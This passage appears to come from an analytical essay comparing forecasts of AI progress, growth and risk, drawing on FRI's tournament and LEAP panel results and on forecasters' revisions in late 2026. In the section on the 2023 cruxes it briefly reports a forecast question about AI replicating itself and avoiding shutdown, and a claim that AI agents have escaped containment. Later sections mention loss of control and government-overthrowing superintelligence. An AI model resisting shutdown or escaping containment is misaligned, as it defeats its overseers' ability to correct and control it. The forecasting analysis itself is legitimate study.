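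Economists who think advanced AI would transform growth tend to think it would transform employment too. But how powerful they think its effects would be has little relation to how soon they expect it. A single scale from "AI is a big deal" to "AI is hype" would obscure this, because an economist who expects rapid progress with mild effects would score as a moderate, and so would one who expects slow progress but fears enormous effects if it speeds up.

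LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, which provides a partial check. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, against 10% for the median economist in the main survey, but both expected growth of 2.5% to 2030. The panel's computer scientists gave rapid progress a lower median chance (15%) than its economists did, yet expected more growth to 2030 if it happened (5% against 3%). The dispute seems to be about effects, at least between these two professions. But these comparisons are between different groups of people, and nobody has published how one person's growth forecast changed when that person's view of AI progress changed.

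### Can the scenarios separate AI from its effects?

The survey's conclusion depends on respondents imagining roughly the same AI when they assume "rapid progress". If they don't, part of what Karger and colleagues count as disagreement about economics is disagreement about AI.

The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, so respondents forecasting 2050 had to make their own assumptions about the next 20 years of AI progress. Suppose two economists both assume moderate progress to 2030, but one thinks AI will then stall and the other thinks it will do every job by 2045. They will forecast very different participation in 2050 because they disagree about AI, but the calculation counts their whole difference as disagreement within a scenario. This could be one reason the share assigned to disagreement within a scenario rises from 11.6% for participation in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050.

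The 2030 forecasts have the opposite problem. They cover growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, ending almost a year before the date the scenarios describe. An economist could believe that the AI in a scenario would transform the economy within a decade and still see little reason to raise a growth forecast for the years before it fully arrives. This pushes the growth forecasts for the different scenarios closer together, and the closer they are, the less disagreement about AI progress can explain differences in economists' overall forecasts.

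Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that each scenario bundles research, programming, creative work and robotics, so people could picture different mixtures under the same name. They judge from the written rationales that this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. That is somewhat reassuring, but robots could matter a great deal for growth, and respondents may have differed widely in how much slower they assumed progress in robotics would be.

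The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it includes both AI that only just meets the description and AI that far exceeds it. This could affect the cluster of high growth and low participation too, since an economist who pictured a more powerful AI would have reason to forecast both.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios probably has little effect on the result. The calculation counts disagreement about the likelihood of slow progress as disagreement about effects, and economists disagreed more about slow progress than about rapid progress. The middle half of their estimates for slow progress ran from 16.8% to 60%. But the two scenarios' median growth forecasts for 2030 differ by only 0.6 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests that reclassifying the disagreement would shift one or two percentage points of the variance, leaving disagreement about effects well ahead.

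Other choices probably reduced the weight of extreme views. The researchers capped growth at 10% when pooling forecasts, to keep a few outliers from dominating. But at least a quarter of AI experts gave a best guess of 10% or more for 2045–49 under rapid progress, and the cap erases most of the difference between 10% and 30%. The calculation also excludes people whose answers implied an impossible distribution for the combined slow and moderate scenario. People who give rapid progress a high probability but have a narrow unconditional range are more likely to give such answers, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people most confident in AI progress.

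The survey's design may also have made answers more similar. Respondents saw a chart of past growth while making their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues accept that this could have anchored them to historical rates. The scenario question showed LEAP experts' average predictions, including about 22% for rapid progress, which could have anchored respondents' views on AI itself. The researchers also invited experts to reconsider answers that looked inconsistent or unusual, which made the combined growth forecasts slightly more conservative.

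None of this explains the economists' low forecasts for 2045–49 under rapid progress. By then, AI able to run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive would have existed for about 15 years, however it developed afterwards. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%. Anyone who thinks AI of at least this level would produce 20% growth disagrees with that economist about its economic effects. The low forecast is firmer evidence for Karger and colleagues' view than the exact percentages in their variance calculation.

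### Why both can be right

Cunningham compared forecasts that assume anything from no further improvement in AI to the automation of every task. Karger and colleagues mostly surveyed people who gave similar odds of AI progress and expected it to have moderate effects. Each conclusion can be true of the forecasts or people it describes.

Whether the dispute is mainly about AI or about its effects depends on how large people expect those effects to be. Economists' average growth forecasts for 2030 rose by about one point under rapid progress. If they had risen by about seven points, with everything else unchanged, disagreement about the probability of rapid progress would have mattered as much as disagreement about its effects. If they had risen by 27 points, as someone who believed GATE's figures might expect, it would have mattered more than ten times as much. People who agree that very advanced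 AI would cause explosive growth therefore disagree mainly about whether and when it will arrive.

Few people who expect an economic explosion took part in the survey. Only 27 respondents worked in the AI industry, and AI experts' median forecast was 5.3% growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues say their sample may not include the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. Their result therefore describes disagreement among economists better than it describes the dispute between economists and those who expect an explosion.

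That second dispute probably involves both kinds of disagreement. According to Cunningham's summary, GATE's growth rates can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, so full automation alone does not explain why its results differ from the economists' forecasts. But a technologist who forecasts 30% growth may also be imagining AI far more capable than in the rapid scenario. To separate the two kinds of disagreement, researchers would have to specify what AI can do during the same years for which they ask about growth. For example, they could ask how fast the economy would grow in 2045–49 if AI could do every job throughout those years.

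## What happened when forecasts met events, 2025 to 2026

Forecasts of growth in the 2040s can't be checked yet, but some forecasts of AI progress can, and both experts and superforecasters underestimated that progress. Those on FRI's panel have since raised their expectations slightly, and several well-known forecasters moved their dates forward by years in November 2026. It is much less clear whether views on danger changed too, because the question FRI asked the same panelists twice was about the size of AI's impact, not its risks.

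### Scoring the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three are tests for language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

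| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four depended on how quickly AI was improving in general, so someone who underestimated one would probably underestimate the rest. Together they are therefore only modest evidence in favour of the experts' forecasts, little more than one outcome would be. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

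The experts also expected more change in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations.

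Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The result still gives some support to the 2023 skeptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, but AI was the subject on which forecasters had expected too little change.

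### What a near-zero correlation can show

FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so this track record supports neither high nor low estimates. If all 169 participants were included in the calculation, the margin of error is about ±0.15, which makes a strong link between accuracy and risk estimates unlikely.

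A moderate link could easily have gone undetected, though. For the thirty or so AI experts alone, the margin of error would be about 0.36. The accuracy scores are also noisy, since they cover only 38 questions and participants didn't all answer the same ones. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates were 0.4, and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the observed correlation would be about 0.18, barely outside the margin of error for the full sample.

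Mixing subjects in one accuracy score could also hide a link between worry about AI and accuracy on the AI questions. Someone who expects rapid change everywhere would have gained points on AI and lost them on climate technology. If such people also worry more about AI, their overall accuracy could look average. Scoring only the AI questions would avoid this, but four closely related outcomes are too few to rank people reliably.

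Even a strong correlation wouldn't settle who is right about extinction, because skill at predicting benchmark scores three years ahead may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and some of them will better distinguish between superforecasters' and experts' views. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. Participants also forecast US spending on computer research and labour force participation in rich countries, so FRI can then compare their accuracy on AI with their accuracy on parts of the economy.

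### Did the panel change its mind?

FRI's expert panel, LEAP, provides direct evidence of whether forecasters changed their views, which scoring old forecasts does not. In summer 2025, and again in Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), panelists forecast how much AI will affect society by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10.

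The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2025, more superforecasters favoured "technology of the decade" than any other level, but by 2026 "technology of the century" had overtaken it.

Individual forecasts changed much more than these averages suggest. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. It's hard to think of news from those nine months that would convince a tenth of a well-informed panel that AI matters far less than they had thought, so some of the large changes in both directions are probably noise. Noise is less likely to explain why both groups' averages rose.

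The gap between the two groups halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. A resolvable disagreement should narrow like this, but the groups were already close on this question. The question also doesn't measure danger, because a technology can reach Level 9 by curing diseases or by causing disasters. LEAP's first three waves provide no baseline for measuring a change in views on extinction. Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating earlier questions in the panel's second year, and to test whether people with accurate short-run forecasts hold distinctive long-run views.

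In Wave 8, FRI also asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

| Median forecast, Wave 8 | Experts | Superforecasters |
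|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

The AGI years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. If the chance of arrival by then is 80%, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their unconditional median would be around 2057.

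Superforecasters gave later dates than experts in 2022, but their dates had since become three years earlier than the experts'. That difference is small, since the experts' middle range runs from 2039 to 2065. Still, the reversal weakens the view that superforecasters expect little from AI. It also offers a way to test why their estimates of extinction risk were low in 2022. If late dates were the main reason, those estimates should since have risen to about the experts' level.

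The shorter dates may not all come from new evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that forecasters are continuing an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents put human-level AI 24 years away, and in 2026 LEAP's experts gave the same figure for AGI. The two surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so the match could be a coincidence. Repeating the LEAP question every year would help test this, because habit becomes a more likely explanation if the answer stays at 24 years.

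### Forecasts that events overtook

Some of the panel's forecasts looked too low within weeks. When Wave 8 opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in METR's tests took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert had forecast, with over seven months of the year remaining.

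In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the order because Anthropic had already released both models. The order still gave anyone who had expected governments to stay passive a reason to reconsider.

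The gap between an event and its official resolution is widest in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. A quarter of experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI has since solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

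The 2027 question will nevertheless almost certainly resolve as "no", because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a two-year wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the LEAP paper, gave 2% for 2027 for that reason, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Even 2030 is uncertain, because the institute announced the prize for the Poincaré conjecture more than seven years after the proof was published.

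A forecaster who gave 2027 a low probability because AI "can't do real mathematics" will score as well as one who did so because they had read the rules. The first forecaster would be wrong to take that score as confirmation of their belief about AI. To find out whose beliefs about AI were right, FRI would have to compare forecasters' written reasons with what happened.

The optimists did better on that comparison. They often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that one problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, might be solved within a year and a half. Pessimists tended to omit the statement or dismiss it as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay Institute president's view that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. The two groups disagreed partly about whom to trust, as in the 2023 collaboration.

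Some pessimists had also thought that solving such a problem would require entirely new kinds of AI. The Navier–Stokes solution settles the question only if people agree on whether the systems of late 2026 are improved versions of the 2025 models or a new kind of AI.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains that many people avoid changing their minds at all. He recalls colleagues who would once have agreed that the time to panic would be when an AI solved a Millennium problem. Now that one has, he hears people deny that anyone ever doubted it would and name a new milestone for reconsidering their worldview. Aaronson doesn't say how common this is, but his description is a reason to be cautious about the conditional forecasts in the 2023 collaboration, which measure only what people say they would think after an event.

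The forecaster Robert de Neufville updated more cleanly, though on a narrow question. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he cites that claim and withdraws it. He now thinks AI is close, partly because FRI announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. He isn't a neutral judge, because he has been working with an AI forecasting company.

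### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

Nearly all of the 2023 collaboration's questions run to 2030, so most can resolve before then only if the event happens.

Events bear most clearly on the mathematics question. If the Navier–Stokes solution meets the question's terms, the skeptics were right to rate the event as more likely than the concerned group did. The solution should hardly change the dispute, because the median skeptic had said in advance that it would leave the risk estimate at about one in a thousand. Aaronson's complaint doesn't apply to skeptics who took that position, since they never said such a result would alarm them.

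The best shared crux, whether an evaluator would find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown in the wild, is harder to judge. Aaronson lists AI agents escaping containment among the predictions that have come true. Escaping a test environment and finishing a three-hour programming task are only part of what the question requires, though they make a "yes" by 2030 more plausible.

The concerned group's most informative questions were about reassuring developments, but public statements from late 2026 show few signs of them. One question was whether experts would accept a theoretical solution to alignment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers. Another question was whether named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On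 Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

FRI would have to ask the 22 participants again to learn whether they kept to their conditional forecasts. The mathematics question would be a good place to start, because a skeptic whose estimate had risen from 0.1% to 1% would have moved far more than the 2023 answers implied.

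### The revisions of November 2026

Several forecasters announced large changes of mind in November 2026. These are individual cases, not a representative sample, because people whose views haven't changed have less reason to post about them. These forecasters also read and interview one another, so their changes of mind may not be independent.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main trigger for the change was a report on Anthropic by METR, which estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.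 METR wouldn't have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

That jump followed a year of smaller changes, some of which did not support fast forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their own *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised that figure to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as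 the one they inferred in November.

Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several methods, whose results range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about its own work, so an error in measuring Anthropic's progress would affect many of them at once. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

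Patel drew on some of the same evidence when he revised his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides the METR report, he cites Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. He also cites OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of AI agents, in which the heaviest tenth of users went from about $1,000 of usage a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

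Patel writes most about mathematics. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI can prove theorems without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields. But he argues that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does, because companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, whether or not anyone understands why they work. The mathematical results are good evidence about AI research if he is right, but weaker evidence if progress in AI depends more on choosing the right questions.

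In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks they came late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, so Mowshowitz asks why people needed three METR staff members to confirm it. One answer is that an independent evaluator is more credible than a company describing its own success. The 2023 participants had also expected to change their views most when people they trusted changed theirs. Several forecasters changed their views after one trusted report, as the 2023 study would lead us to expect, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

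### Did their other beliefs move too?

The AI Futures forecasters called for action more urgently when they shortened their date. They want an industry-wide pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement. But they had already published proposals for slowing AI development before the METR report, so the new date made an existing worry more pressing. Christiano also combines an early date with high risk. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government could exist within a year.

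Mowshowitz is worried about superintelligence but doesn't have the shortest timeline. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting by treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He says nobody has shown him a plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it arrives that soon.

Patel moved his forecast date by years but kept one of his economic views. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still maintains that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, and that GPT-6 could not automate all office work. He used to treat that weakness as a reason for long timelines. He now thinks AI can automate AI research first, and that the resulting progress will supply the missing abilities.

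Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still has relatively long timelines. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about timing mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI has fully automated AI research. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude. METR's report only partly addresses the question, because it shows how much AI is helping now, while computing power is still growing, not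 how long AI could keep improving itself without more computing power.

Kokotajlo and Erdil seem to fit the usual pattern of beliefs. Kokotajlo has the earlier date and expects people to lose control unless companies slow down substantially, while Erdil has the later date and thinks it is too early to pause. They also disagree about how future AIs will treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice, which agreeing on a date would not resolve. They do agree that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

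We will soon be able to test the part about timing. If no such AI exists by 2029, someone who had trusted both men equally should favour Erdil's forecast by at least 1.6 to 1, because he gave that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it at most 50%. If it does exist by then, they should favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1 (at least 50% against 20%).
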